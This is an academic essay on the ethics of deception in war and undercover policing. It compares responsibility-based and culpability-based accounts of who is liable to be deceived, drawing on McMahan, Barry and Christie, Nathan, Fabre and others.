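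These writers did not all judge the soldiers on the wrong side in the same way. Steinhoff notes that Augustine thought a soldier could innocently obey an ungodly king, whereas Aquinas said that people must not obey the ungodly commands of tyrants. The Spanish theologians Francisco de Vitoria and Francisco Suárez also rejected moral equality, and McMahan has since acknowledged that they did so before him.

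### Lazar's dilemma

Lazar finds McMahan's case against moral equality persuasive but argues that McMahan's alternative cannot give the results he wants. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable to be killed, then voters and taxpayers who support an unjust war are liable too, and few people besides children are exempt, which leads towards total war. If liability requires more responsibility than that, many soldiers are exempt too. Their enemies cannot tell in battle how responsible each soldier is, so in practice they would have to give up fighting, which leads towards a kind of pacifism.

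McMahan defends a middle position, on which most soldiers in an unjust war are liable and most civilians are not. Someone who goes armed into a war zone is prepared to kill if necessary, so he endangers others even if he never fires. Lazar had pointed to the many people on an aircraft carrier who do no fighting, and McMahan answers that the planes could not fly without them. A single vote or tax payment makes almost no difference to a war, and killing the taxpayer would not stop it. McMahan compares civilians to the ordinary drivers in his area, and soldiers to a driver who is looking for him and intends to run him over.

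A few soldiers will still not be liable. McMahan imagines an army in which they make up about 5 per cent. Because the other side cannot distinguish them from the others, he treats their deaths as similar to the unintended deaths of civilians near a military target, which can be proportionate if they are few enough.

The pacifist side of the dilemma is much weaker for deception than for killing. If the bar for liability is high, defenders may sometimes fool a soldier who is not liable, but making him believe that a bridge is mined is a far smaller wrong than killing him, and it would be strange to give up decoys to avoid it.

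McMahan's arguments protect civilians less well against deception than against killing. He relies largely on the claim that killing them would be far out of proportion to their small share of responsibility, but lying to them might well be proportionate. He already accepts that voters and taxpayers could be liable to certain economic sanctions, and many people would rather believe a false news bulletin for an evening than lose their jobs. His point that killing a voter achieves nothing is also harder to apply to lies, because one false broadcast can reach a million voters and might turn them against the war. The main protection left is that the listeners would include children and people who had marched against the invasion, and the broadcaster could not exclude them.

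### Steinhoff on bystanders

Steinhoff accepts that the two sides in a war can be morally unequal, but he thinks they rarely are in modern wars. Soldiers with a just cause nearly always kill some bystanders or help others to do so. He prefers to call these deaths "concomitant slaughter" rather than "collateral damage". They may be justified, but the bystanders had a right not to be killed, and in his view soldiers who violate that right become liable to attack.

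McMahan (2008), in *Justification and Liability in War*, replies that justification defeats liability. He borrows a case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a hiker caught in a snowstorm breaks into an empty cabin and burns some furniture to survive. The hiker owes the owner compensation, but the owner would have had no right to fight him off. McMahan concedes that soldiers who kill bystanders recklessly or needlessly become liable. He adds that many just combatants go through a war without directly endangering a bystander, so attacking them protects nobody.

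This reply still allows bystanders to defend themselves. McMahan imagines a pilot on the just side who is about to bomb a military site, knowing that the blast will kill civilians just across the border in a neutral country. The civilians have an anti-aircraft gun. McMahan thinks they may shoot the pilot down, even though the pilot is justified and not liable, because people do not always have to submit to being wronged. A false radio call cancelling the mission would protect the civilians just as well without killing the pilot, so presumably they may use that instead.

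The invaders gain much less from Steinhoff's argument than the civilians do. Even if Steinhoff is right, the defender would be liable only to tricks that protect bystanders. If the defender's missile endangered a village, the invaders could trick him into aiming it elsewhere. The inflatable tanks don't protect any villagers, unless everything that weakens the defending army counts as protecting them. McMahan thinks Steinhoff must assume something like this, namely that just combatants endanger bystanders for as long as the war lasts, even when they are asleep. He objects that the same reasoning would make every driver liable to be killed. And if the defenders held the river with decoys and false messages alone, Steinhoff's argument would not apply, unless one of the messages sent the column through a village.

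### The verdict on the six people

| Person | May the other side deceive them? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The officer | Yes | He leads an unjust attack, knows that it is unjust and has no excuse |
| The deceived conscript | Probably | He knows that tanks kill people, but he may have had no way to learn the truth about the war |
| The coerced conscript | Yes, with more restraint | Duress reduces his responsibility without removing it |
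| The saboteur | No | He threatens nobody unjustly and has a good reason for being there |
| The defender | No | He is protecting people from an unjust attack |
| The propagandist | Yes | He helps to sustain the unjust threat, though he never fires a shot |

The verdict on the saboteur is open to some doubt. McMahan says that a harmless soldier is still responsible for looking dangerous. He compares the soldier to a practical joker who pretends to be about to murder someone who turns out to have a gun. If the victim shoots, the joker is mostly to blame. But the saboteur, unlike the joker, has an excellent reason for his appearance. If justification defeats liability for the defender, it should also defeat liability for the saboteur, and the false report wrongs him even though the defenders could not have known it.

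## Culpability as the ground of permission

The deceived conscript thinks he is driving his tank to stop a massacre. If the story were true, he would be doing something brave and good. On McMahan's theory he has probably still lost rights, because he knowingly chose to do something dangerous and his side turned out to be in the wrong. On the rival view, people lose rights only if they are to blame. Barry and Christie defend a version of this view for soldiers, but admit that few philosophers now agree with them.

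### Responsibility without fault

Barry and Christie object that McMahan's standard of responsibility is too low. Every soldier knows that weapons are dangerous, so the standard makes almost every soldier on the unjust side liable, however good his reasons for fighting. Barry and Christie doubt that so little responsibility can make a moral difference between two innocent people.

Barry and Christie imagine that Jocelyn attacks John through no fault of her own, and that he can save his hand only by cutting off her leg. Even if John is right to do it, it seems he should try to compensate her afterwards. But someone who is liable has no claim to compensation, so Jocelyn does not seem to be liable. Barry and Christie also point out that a full excuse normally ends liability in criminal law, and they ask why it should not do so in morality.

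Their main example is *People v. Young*, a 1962 New York case. Young saw two middle-aged men hitting and struggling with a youth. He reasonably took this for an assault, went to help, and pulled at the men or punched them. They were plain-clothes detectives trying to arrest the youth for disorderly conduct, and one of them ended up with a broken leg. The legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt thinks that Young deserved praise, and that most people would want others who had to decide on the spot to do the same.

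Barry and Christie then ask what a third person may do if she comes across the fight and knows all the facts. She may hurt Young a little to protect the detectives. If he had lost rights that the detectives kept, she would be allowed to hurt him more than she could hurt one of them, but Barry and Christie doubt that she is. They think it would be strange if someone could lose his rights by doing what he was morally required to do on the evidence he had.

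The case is more persuasive when the harm is a broken leg than when it is a death. If Young had been about to kill a detective by mistake, many people would want the third person to save the detective even if Young died as a result, just as McMahan would save the pedestrian even if the careful driver died.

Deception is usually closer to the broken leg. Suppose the third person stops Young by shouting that someone is stealing his car. Nobody would blame her for the lie, but she would probably want to find him later and explain. She would feel no such need if she had told a mugger the same lie. This is some evidence that a lie wrongs a blameless person even when it is justified.

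### Desert and apology

The popular explanation of self-defence is that attackers deserve the harm done to them. McMahan objects that if someone deserves a harm, there is a reason to inflict it even when nobody needs protecting, whereas self-defence justifies only harm that somebody has to suffer. Gardner and Tanguay-Renaud (2011), in *Desert and Avoidability in Self-Defense*, try to defend part of the popular explanation. Many people think that guilt makes it permissible to punish someone, but that the reason to punish must be some further good, such as deterrence. In self-defence, guilt might likewise remove the duty not to hurt the attacker, while the need for protection would be the reason to hurt him.

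They eventually concede that desert cannot set the limits of self-defence. If either the attacker or the victim must die and neither deserves to, someone still has to decide who should bear the harm. But they keep a smaller role for desert. A defender who harms an attacker more than he deserves breaches a duty to him, even if she is fully justified, and she may owe him an apology and compensation. This fits Jocelyn well and also fits Young.

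They also find a gap in McMahan's theory. He thinks that a partial excuse reduces liability, so they ask why a complete excuse does not end it. McMahan replies that blame is a high degree of responsibility. An excuse reduces a person's responsibility for a particular outcome, and a blamelessly ignorant person may have very little left. That explains why liability shrinks, but it does not fully explain why the deceived conscript keeps any, since McMahan holds that ignorance removes all liability from the man with the phone. The difference must be that the conscript could foresee some danger, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough to make him liable.

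Gardner and Tanguay-Renaud's principle gives only limited support to a culpability rule for deception, because it covers only harm that someone inflicts intentionally. They say it does not apply to a defender who plays dead, or to one who plans only to trap, distract or deceive an attacker, if any resulting harm is not part of the plan. The false report about the bridge would work even if nobody in the column got hurt, so on their principle it does not matter whether anyone there is to blame. The principle does cover a faked order that makes a gunner shell his own comrades, because the order is meant to cause harm. To extend the culpability rule to the false report, one has to hold, as Kantians do, that misleading a person can wrong him even when it does him no harm.

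### Ferzan's conditions

Ferzan's *Culpable Aggression* (2012) gives a stricter definition. An aggressor is liable if he forms an intention to kill the defender purposefully, knowingly or recklessly, has no justification or excuse, and will succeed unless the defender kills him first. He is also liable if, without justification or excuse, he acts in a way that he knows may make the defender believe he meets the first condition. The second condition covers McMahan's practical joker but not the saboteur, who has a justification for looking like an invader.

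According to Ferzan, if aggressors forfeit their rights, the defender may kill as many of them as she needs to, outsiders may help only her, and she owes no compensation. These consequences seem right for the officer but much less so for a thousand deceived conscripts.

The view is also attractive because it makes whoever culpably caused a mistake bear the resulting harm. McMahan's *Self-Defense and Culpability* (2005) describes a woman who loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the chambers, points it at a man's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. He kills her, and the chamber turns out to have been empty. On an earlier version of Ferzan's view, he was justified because she was to blame for making him choose. But if a villain had convinced her that the bullet was a blank and the man was a willing participant in a psychology experiment, she would be blameless and he would not be justified,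 although he saw and knew the same things. McMahan thinks it odd that the law should treat the two killings differently.

### What each excuse removes

*Blameless ignorance* removes blame most completely. Barry and Christie point out that someone like Young cannot know he is acting wrongly. They leave room for a narrower rule, which would protect people who reasonably believe they are doing their duty or more than their duty, but not people who reasonably believe only that they are doing nothing wrong. McMahan doubts that anyone could draw this line. An ambulance driver on the way to an accident seems to have a better claim to protection than someone driving to the shops, but other drivers fall between the two, such as those taking a child to the doctor, a sick dog to the vet, or a paper on self-defence to a philosophy colloquium.

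In *Excuses for the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Lang (2011) accepts that soldiers in an unjust war have no justification for fighting but thinks that conscientious ones may have an excuse. He compares them to a man whose firm recovers stolen goods but sometimes, through error or corruption, sends its staff to commit robberies. The man refuses any job he recognises as a robbery, but one day the limited evidence misleads him into taking part in one. To establish that a soldier has this excuse, one would need to know what he could have found out, how long he had and whether he tried.

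A recruit who fights despite doubting that his war is just has a weaker excuse than the deceived conscript, who is blamelessly ignorant because he has never heard any objections. In *Collectivist Defenses of the Moral Equality of Combatants*, McMahan describes a recruit with little education and little time to decide, who knows that his society is divided over a war and finds some of the objections plausible. Vitoria thought that such a man had to obey his prince. McMahan thinks that he should refuse, because losing one soldier will hardly affect the war effort if the war is just, but if it is unjust, he will be killing innocent people.

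*Indoctrination* can produce the same kind of ignorance over many years. Barry and Christie mention a young Taliban soldier whose innocent relatives died in a drone strike when he was a child, and who then went to a school run by fanatics. He may be justified in believing that he must defend his village. A North Korean soldier might similarly have good reason to think that his country was defending itself when it had actually attacked. Such a belief fully excuses a soldier only if it is reasonable given the information he had, so it matters how early the teaching began, whether he had access to other sources, and how he responded to evidence against it. It also matters what he was taught. The North Korean is mistaken only about the facts, since he would be right to fight if his country really had been attacked. A soldier who has learned that foreigners' lives are worthless is also wrong about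 morality, and it is much less clear that this excuses him.

A conscript under *duress* knows that the war is wrong but is coerced into fighting. McMahan thinks that duress excuses people roughly in proportion to the harm they are threatened with, so a threat of execution excuses far more than a threat of lost pay. How much it excuses also depends on whether the threat was credible, whether the soldier could have slipped away, and what the army made him do. McMahan adds that most soldiers do not fight under irresistible coercion, so the coerced conscript is an unusually strong case of duress.

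Barry and Christie do not think that duress protects a soldier from attack, but they have some trouble explaining why. Perhaps duress removes all blame, because nobody could reasonably expect him to choose death, but he is liable anyway. He would then be an exception to the rule that liability requires blame. Or perhaps he is still to blame, but other people are in no position to blame him because they would probably have done the same. This is consistent with the rule, but it is a harsh judgment of a man whose own side would shoot him if he stopped fighting. On Ferzan's definition, an aggressor with an excuse is not liable, so a coerced conscript keeps his rights if duress fully excuses him.

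Youth can exempt a person from moral demands altogether, which McMahan distinguishes from having an excuse for wrongdoing. A tiger that eats a missionary needs no excuse, because moral demands do not apply to tigers. A small child whom adults have drugged and armed may be in a similar position, though older children usually are not. *Child Soldiers* observes that parents who find a child tormenting the cat react quite differently than they would if the dog did it, and that even brutalised children may be able to see that killing people indiscriminately is wrong.

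The child's exact age therefore matters less to his culpability than how the army recruited him, what he has lived through and what he understands. Sutherland's *Are they to blame?* (2024) draws on psychological research into how trauma and exposure to conflict affect moral competence. Sutherland argues that a child soldier can be both a victim and a perpetrator, whereas legal discussions tend to treat child soldiers only as victims.

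### The Duped Soldiers

Barry and Christie discuss a case that Jonathan Quong raises against the whole approach. A totalitarian regime convinces some young soldiers that it is good and just and that its evil neighbours, the Gloops, keep attacking it. The lies are subtle, and the soldiers have every reason to believe them. The regime then orders them to destroy a Gloop village. It tells them the village is a terrorist camp preparing a major attack, but only civilians live there. Peacekeepers from a neutral country can save the villagers, but only by killing the soldiers.

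Quong thinks the peacekeepers would have no grounds to attack if the soldiers were no more liable than the villagers. Barry and Christie reply that the peacekeepers can treat the groups as equally innocent and save the larger one. That explains why they may kill ten soldiers to save a hundred villagers, but not why they may kill a hundred soldiers to save ten villagers, which Barry and Christie admit might also seem right.

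They offer two explanations for this. The first is that any soldier should realise that destroying a whole village to get at a terrorist cell is disproportionate, so the soldiers are not blameless. But this changes the case, because Quong's soldiers think the whole place is a camp. The second explanation is more convincing. Most people think it is worse to harm defenceless civilians than soldiers, even innocent soldiers, and this may account for the reaction to Quong's story. If the duped soldiers were attacking a Gloop army unit, and running extra risks to keep Gloop casualties down, it would be much less obvious that they were liable.

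But suppose that a hundred duped soldiers attack ten Gloop soldiers who are defending their homes. If the peacekeepers only count lives, they must let the ten die, which is hard to accept. Barry and Christie have shown, without assuming that the soldiers are liable, that the peacekeepers may save Quong's villagers, but not that innocent attackers and innocent defenders are on a par in every case.

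The difficulty mostly disappears if the peacekeepers can fake an order cancelling the attack. The false order would save everyone, and the peacekeepers could send it without first deciding whether the soldiers had lost any rights.

### Excused but still liable

McMahan agrees with much of what his critics say about blame. He thinks that most soldiers in unjust wars act wrongly, but that most of them have excuses, some of them complete, and that many do not deserve punishment. But he denies that an excuse settles whether someone may attack them. Punishment depends on guilt, while liability to defensive harm depends on who should bear a harm that someone must bear. It may be fairer for a blameless person to bear that harm if he created the danger.

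McMahan compares this to strict liability in civil law, where someone may have to pay for damage he took every reasonable care to avoid. The comparison only partly supports him, since he concedes that civil law would not make his careful driver pay if he injured the pedestrian. McMahan thinks the law would be more just if it did, though there may be practical reasons against it.

His distinction seems right in principle, since asking whom to blame is different from asking who should bear a loss. But the answers may still depend on each other. The argument for making the driver bear the whole harm assumes that he chose to drive for his own purposes. The deceived conscript did not choose to serve, and he thinks he is risking his life for strangers.

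### Equality between blameless soldiers

If the deceived conscript is blameless, he has done nothing to lose his rights, and neither has the defender aiming a missile at him. The culpability view therefore makes them moral equals, as Walzer's does, but because both have kept their immunity rather than lost it. Barry and Christie are clear that this gives neither side a licence to kill. The equality is only partial, since the officer is to blame and the defender is not.

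Lang describes two soldiers, Orange and Purple, who fight each other in two wars. Orange's side is in the right in the first war and Purple's in the second. Both men are conscientious and would refuse to fight for a cause they thought unjust. On McMahan's theory, each would normally be liable in one war and not in the other, although neither man has changed. On the culpability view, both keep their rights throughout if each had good enough evidence for his mistaken belief.

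How much equality this restores depends on how many soldiers are blameless. Kutz points out that a whole country may innocently believe that a neighbour is committing genocide or amassing weapons of mass destruction. David Rodin answers that soldiers, like leaders, can be held to a standard of reasonable belief. Barry and Christie reply that this concedes the point, because many soldiers in unjust wars would meet that standard. They accept that a just war may then be considerably harder to justify, since deliberately killing these soldiers would gravely wrong them.

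The idea that innocent enemies deserve special care is old. *Child Soldiers* quotes Vitoria's advice to the Spanish in case American Indians attacked them out of understandable fear. Vitoria said the Spanish could defend themselves, but with as little harm as possible, because the fear made their attackers innocent.

The false report and the inflatable tanks therefore each mislead a man who has not lost his claim to the truth. One deception may still be justified and the other not, because the defenders are trying to save their towns and the invaders are trying to take someone else's mines.

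Even a soldier on the just side could lose rights because he is blameworthy. Suppose a defender knows nothing about the war and fights because he enjoys killing. Barry and Christie note that he might be liable if a person could lose rights without causing an unjust threat, but they leave that question open. As most people understand the culpability rule, he keeps his rights because the people he threatens are attacking his country unjustly.

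### The blameworthy civilian

The propagandist is to blame if anyone is. McMahan distinguishes a narrow culpability view, on which only people who culpably pose a threat are liable, from a broader one that also includes those culpably responsible for a threat that others pose. The propagandist is liable only on the broader view. That view is more plausible, since otherwise a man could keep his rights by getting someone else to do his killing. On that view, the defenders may lie to the propagandist, for instance by sending him a forged notice that his ministry has cancelled the next recruitment broadcast.

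The propagandist is liable only to deceptions that might help to stop the war. McMahan asks Ferzan what a person must be culpable for, and gives the example of a driver lying to his wife on the phone. The lie does not entitle a pedestrian to shoot him over the small risk his driving poses to her. Likewise, the propagandist's own affairs would not entitle the defenders to anything.

The case is less clear for a second propagandist who tries just as hard but whose broadcasts never leave the studio because the transmitter is broken. McMahan finds it plausible that culpable failed attempts can make people liable, but he cannot find a principled limit. If a failed attempt can make someone liable, perhaps an intention can too, or an attempt from last year.

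The rule also includes many people with much smaller roles. A voter who supports the invasion because she wants cheap minerals may be more to blame than a deceived conscript driving a tank, so she could be liable to deception while he is not. Barry and Christie report a later proposal by Lazar that would avoid this odd result. On his account, a person can become liable either by being responsible without blame for a large contribution to an unjust threat, or by being to blame for a fairly small one. That could cover both the conscript and the voter, but it gives up the claim that blame is always necessary for liability.

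### The six people and their excuses

| Person | To blame for an unjust threat? | Liable to be deceived? |
|---|---|---|
| The officer | Yes; he knows the war is unjust and could resign | Yes |
| The deceived conscript | Probably not; he had no way to learn the truth | Probably not |
| The coerced conscript | Disputed; he knows the war is wrong but faces death if he refuses | Yes for Barry and Christie; no for Ferzan if his excuse is complete |
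| The saboteur | No; he is trying to stop the invasion | No |
| The defender | No; he is protecting the towns | No |
| The propagandist | Yes; he knows the story is false and has no excuse | Yes, on the broader view |

Someone who is not liable keeps his claim against being deceived, but others may still be justified in overriding it. The defenders cannot send the false report to the officer alone, so the lie wrongs some of the men who hear it, but it may be permissible if it saves the towns. The defenders may simply owe the saboteur and the deceived conscript an explanation after the war, as the woman owed the farmer one about his barn.

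## Liability to be deceived, and the deception of people who are not liable

The responsibility rule and the culpability rule differ on the deceived conscript, but both come from arguments about killing. Philosophers who write about undercover police and spies have had to address deception directly, since an undercover agent may lie to someone for months without physically harming him.

Mahon argues that permission to use force on someone does not bring permission to deceive him. If he is right, we cannot settle who may be deceived just by asking who may be attacked. The police, for example, may be entitled to order a suspect out of his mobile home at gunpoint but not to lure him out by falsely telling him that his sister has been in a car accident. But Mahon is comparing force and deception that do equal harm, so his argument gives the defenders no reason to prefer a missile to a less harmful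 false report about a bridge.

### Undercover policing

In *The Ethics of Undercover Policing* (2022), Christopher Nathan argues that people can make themselves liable to some forms of undercover policing through their own actions. He models this liability on self-defence, and rejects the view that good results always justify the methods. Someone involved in crime loses the right not to be deceived and manipulated to prevent that crime, as long as this is necessary and proportionate. Anyone else the police deceive keeps that right, and only a lesser-evil justification can override it.

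A reviewer of the book imagines an undercover officer, Paul, who spends months working his way into a ruthless gang until its head, Derek, trusts him as an adviser. Derek has no legitimate complaint about being deceived. But his mother, who believes he runs an honest business, does have one if Paul befriends her to rise faster in the gang. Paul may still be justified in deceiving her, but he is not permitted to deceive her as gravely as he deceives Derek, and the police may owe her something afterwards. Undercover work normally involves people like her. *Being watched* (Loftus, 2024) describes undercover officers dealing face to face, sometimes for long periods, with their targets and with other members of the public.

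It is less clear what Derek has done to lose his right. Nathan sometimes writes that people become liable by culpably threatening criminal activity, which sounds like a culpability rule. But he also calls a man who helps distribute images of child abuse "morally culpable for a threat", and explains that he means the man is "responsible for a possible harm". Most of his discussion relies on responsibility, which puts him close to McMahan.

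Whether liability requires responsibility or culpability makes no difference in Derek's case, because he knows what he is doing and could stop. It does matter for a driver who carries the gang's guns because Derek has threatened to burn his house down. If responsibility is enough, Paul can befriend the driver under a false name without wronging him. But if liability requires culpability, and duress fully excuses the driver, then he has the same complaint as Derek's mother.

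The first of the reviewer's two objections is that some people seem liable to deception although they threaten no clear harm. Dom designs a scheme that will help others evade more than $1,000,000 in tax next year. The loss will be spread over so many public services that perhaps nobody will be noticeably worse off. Debbie illegally imports marijuana and sells it to people who accept whatever harm it does them. Neither seems to have much of a complaint if an undercover officer tricks them. One could argue that Dom's tiny harms add up to a serious one, but philosophers disagree about whether small harms to many people add up in that way.

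The reviewer suggests that states may have good reason to ban activities that tend to be harmful, and that taking part in such an activity can make a person liable to deception, at least if catching him would deter others. In war, a similar principle would make it easier to justify deceiving soldiers who contribute nothing, such as a clerk in the invading army whose files nobody reads. That would bring liability to deception closer to the status rule, but only for soldiers on the side whose war is unjust.

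A man who sells chalk as cocaine is a slightly different case, because he only pretends to do something harmful. Most theories of self-defence imply that an aggressor who is bluffing forfeits no rights, since he poses no threat. *The Bluff* (2017) argues that a person's insincere acts can also change his rights if he culpably makes someone else believe he has forfeited them. On that reasoning, the chalk seller would have no complaint against a policeman who deceived him by posing as a customer.

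The second objection is that desert may be what mainly justifies deceiving Derek. Suppose that Paul finds a computer logged in to all of the gang's bank accounts. He could empty them and finish the gang. If Derek is liable only because he is responsible for a threat, Paul should do it at once, because further deception is unnecessary. But most police forces would want him to stay until he had enough evidence for a trial. The reviewer suggests that Derek is liable to deception mainly as a means of bringing him to justice. This would also explain why Paul may not simply kill him, even if the gang sometimes causes serious injuries. Punishing a murderer matters much less than preventing a murder, so it justifies less harm. Nathan's reasons against killing gangsters are largely practical. He is open to a mixed view, on which desert can justify some deception that preventing the threat does not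 require.

This is a good objection to a theory of policing, but it has less force in war. Once the column has stopped, the defenders have what they wanted and do not need to prosecute the officer. Desert would matter if they were deceiving him to get evidence of a war crime. In *Reply to Critics*, Fabre (2023) imagines a state that spies during a war partly to collect information for later prosecutions. That state might have reason to keep up a deception after the danger had passed.

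### Dirty hands

Nathan prefers his view to a "dirty hands" model of undercover policing, on which officers must do wrong to achieve something necessary. He objects that this model would put wrongdoing at the centre of police work. He argues that the public would remain uneasy, and that officers who thought their work was wrong would probably become even more secretive. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2024) defend the model in *Policing, undercover policing and ‘dirty hands’*, arguing that it need not imply that anyone acts wrongly.

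Hill and colleagues adapt three versions of the model from the philosopher János Kis. In the most tragic version, two moral demands conflict and neither overrides the other, so a person does wrong whatever she chooses. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, for example, a mother must choose which of her two children will die, or lose both. Hill and colleagues think police officers are hardly ever in her position, because officers chose the job and can usually decline to set a particular trap.

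In another version, one demand outweighs the other, but the outweighed demand still creates a duty to make amends. Hill and colleagues doubt that this is a real dilemma. If the officer can make full amends, nothing bad remains. If she can't repair the damage, she has no duty to repair it, assuming that people are obliged to do only what they can.

Hill and colleagues favour a version in which an act can be right overall and still have a morally bad aspect. A field surgeon might save a soldier with a treatment he expressly refused. She may have done the right thing, but she has also violated his autonomy, which is still bad despite the good result. Remorse may be appropriate if the bad aspect is grave, and disappointment if it is minor, but not guilt. They extend this to any policing that uses force or coercion, including ordinary arrests. In response to Nathan's worry about secrecy, they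 argue that officers who do such things owe an explanation to the people they affect, so the model makes public accountability more important.

Hill and colleagues apply their view mainly to entrapment, in which the police get someone to commit a crime so that they can prosecute him. In one British case, officers posing on social media as "Abu Yusuf" drew a man into trying to buy weapons and a bomb. Entrapment influences a person's reasoning to get him to choose to do wrong. Hill and colleagues count this as bad, but think a large enough benefit can outweigh it. The false report about the bridge isn't bad in this way, because it gets the officer to stop, which he ought to have done anyway. A faked order to burn a village, sent to discredit the invaders, would be much more like entrapment, though it would also harm the village if carried out.

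The liability view and this version of dirty hands are compatible. The officer in the column may have no complaint about the false report, but a decent person would still rather not lie to him. As Hill and colleagues note, Nathan accepts in his book that liability and consent do not explain all undercover work. For people who have lost no rights, the version about amends seems more useful than Hill and colleagues allow. They set it aside largely because it does not preserve a dilemma, but someone who has lied to Derek's mother may care less about whether he faced a true dilemma than about what he now owes her.

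### Fighters who threaten fundamental rights

Fabre gives a similar account of espionage in *Spying through a Glass Darkly* (2022). She thinks spying is justified only as a means of preventing violations of fundamental moral rights, by which she means rights to the freedoms and resources people need to lead a flourishing life.

In *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, Fabre (2024) restates her simplest case, Infiltration. Green is in conflict with Blue, a quasi-state organisation trying to conquer territory by both conventional and terrorist means. Asset, one of Green's agents, befriends some of Blue's guerrilla fighters under a false identity. He learns about a possible attack and reports it, and Green plans to eliminate the fighters before they can strike. Fabre holds that the fighters have forfeited their right not to be deceived.

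Skerker would probably say that by taking part in a practice that involves deception, the soldiers had waived their right not to be deceived. On Fabre's account, it matters what they are fighting for. If Blue sent an agent to befriend Green's soldiers to help with its conquest, the soldiers would not have forfeited that right, even if they used camouflage and decoys every day.

Fabre's more general conditions for harming people suggest that blame is not required either. One is that the person unjustifiably contributes to a violation of someone's fundamental rights. The deceived conscript does this whatever he believes, because there is no massacre for him to stop. Another is that the person unjustifiably fails to protect someone from such a violation. This goes further than any of the three rules. Suppose that a villager knows where Blue will attack and could safely warn Green, but can't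 be bothered. He threatens nobody, yet it may be permissible to trick him into revealing the location. Fabre also allows harm to someone who meets neither condition if it serves a sufficiently weighty end, or is a side effect of pursuing one. In every case, the harm must be necessary, proportionate and likely to work.

### How much deception a small share of responsibility allows

If liability comes in degrees, a person could be liable to a minor deception but not to a grave one. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan distinguishes two kinds of proportionality that help to explain how. *Narrow* proportionality forbids harming liable people more than they are liable to be harmed. *Wide* proportionality requires the harm to people who are not liable to be substantially less than the harm it prevents. Applying the narrow test to a conscript with a good excuse would require some idea of how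 much harm he is liable to suffer.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that the harm a person is liable to equals his share of responsibility for a threat multiplied by the harm threatened, and that a death counts as a harm of 100. The conscript is about to kill one defender, but his state has lied to him so thoroughly that his share of responsibility is only 0.1. He is therefore liable to a harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10. Suppose also that believing a false report for one night is a harm of 1 to him, and that a 5 per cent risk of death is a harm of 5.

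| What the false report does to the conscript | Cost to him | Within his limit of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Halts his tank for the night | 1 | Yes |
| Sends him along a road where he has a 5 per cent chance of dying | 1 + 5 = 6 | Yes |
| Sends him along a road where he has a 20 per cent chance of dying | 1 + 20 = 21 | No |
| Leads him into an ambush that kills him | 1 + 100 = 101 | No |

The limit is a maximum, and a person may be liable to less. McMahan thinks that nobody can be liable to a harm that would achieve nothing, so if the column has already turned back, the conscript is not liable to any further deception, whatever his share of responsibility. McMahan also thinks that people are generally not liable to unnecessary harm. If halting the tank would protect the defender just as well as sending it along the dangerous road, the conscript is not liable to being sent along that road, even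 though 6 is less than 10.

The formula has some awkward results. If the conscript's shell would kill twenty people, his limit rises to 0.1 × 2,000 = 200, which is more than enough to permit the ambush. That may be right, but it means a small share of responsibility protects hardly anyone who operates a heavy weapon.

The formula also conflicts with McMahan's verdict on the careful driver. If the driver's share is 0.01, he is liable to a harm of only 1, but McMahan permits the pedestrian to blow up his car. On McMahan's theory, degrees of responsibility matter most when people can divide the harm or choose a smaller one. Deception often makes this possible. The pedestrian could only kill or die, but defenders with a radio may be able to stop the column with no harm beyond one night's delay.

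### When a ruse sets up a killing

In the last row of the illustration, the harm of the false report includes the ambush. Someone might object that the radio operator only told a lie and that other soldiers did the shooting. On that view, if the lie did 1 unit of harm and the shooting did 100, only the shooting would exceed the conscript's limit, and the operator could lure him to his death without wronging him.

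That is hard to accept. Asset may never fire a shot at the fighters he has befriended, but he lies to them so that Green can kill them. The lies may be a permissible step towards killing them if the killing is itself permissible, but otherwise they are part of a wrongful killing. A ruse meant to get its victim killed seems to count as killing as well as deception.

The question is harder when planners expect a deception to cause deaths they do not intend. Fabre discusses two Allied operations from the Second World War. In one, which she calls Operation Crossbow, the Allies used spy networks to feed the Germans false information about where German rockets were landing. The Germans shortened the range, which saved lives in central London but led to deaths in the south of the city. In the other, as she describes it, the British let the German navy sink some Allied ships to hide that they had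 broken the Enigma code, and thousands of sailors died.

Fabre thinks Crossbow was harder to justify, because the Allies contributed to the deaths in south London but only allowed the deaths at sea. Christie (2024), in *Espionage and The Harming of Innocents*, thinks allowing the deaths does not make Enigma any easier to justify. Unlike the people of south London, the sailors had a role in the plan to deceive the Germans, because they kept up the appearance that the code was safe by sailing on unprotected and unprepared. Christie compares the sailors to a patient, Jim, whose doctor withholds a life-saving drug so that she can watch his disease progress and learn how to save five others.

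Fabre replies that the doctor needs Jim to die of his illness, whereas the British did not need the sailors to die. If some disease had killed all of them just before the attack, the Germans would still have believed that their code was safe. Christie answers that the plan required the ships to look unprepared, and that this exposed the sailors to so much danger. Christie is probably right that the plan used the sailors, and Fabre is probably right that it did not require their deaths. In any case, both think each deception has to justify the deaths.

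The same distinction applies to the conscript. A false report might send him to a ford where he could drown, or into an ambush. Both might be equally dangerous, but the ruse can still succeed if he crosses the ford safely, whereas the ambush is meant to kill him.

### The commander's relatives

Much less has been written about deceiving people who have no part in the fighting. In *Collateral Deception*, Muhammad notes that existing ethical frameworks for military deception mainly address combatants, and proposes one that also classifies and measures harm to civilians.

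Fabre's second infiltration case shows why civilians need separate treatment. Green has good reason to believe that a senior Blue commander is preparing an attack on its territory. Asset joins the commander's household and lives among his relatives, who contribute nothing to the attack. He has to deceive them as well as the commander, and he collects information about them.

In her book, Fabre treated the deception of the relatives as a side effect. Under the doctrine of double effect, harming innocent people in pursuit of a good end can be permissible if one foresees the harm but does not intend it. Christie objects that Asset does intend to deceive the relatives. He has to keep them fooled because they might tell the commander if they found out who he was. Christie therefore calls them latent threats, unlike civilians who happen to live near a military target.

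This suggests one justification for deceiving the relatives, which is to stop them from endangering Asset and his mission. It is weaker than the justification for deceiving someone who is already a threat. Christie imagines a relative called Rebecca, who has no idea what the commander does. If she caught Asset lying, she might reasonably think he was up to no good and report him. But he might also explain himself, and she might keep his secret. She might even understand his mission and blackmail him.

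The other justification, which Christie calls paternalistic, appeals to Rebecca's own interests. If she were about to expose Asset, he could be justified in seriously harming her to save his life, even if she were blameless. By deceiving her now, he keeps her out of that situation. Christie imagines Asset explaining this to her after the operation. If Asset can also show that infiltrating the family did less harm than any other way of achieving his goal, Christie thinks she has reason to welcome having been deceived.

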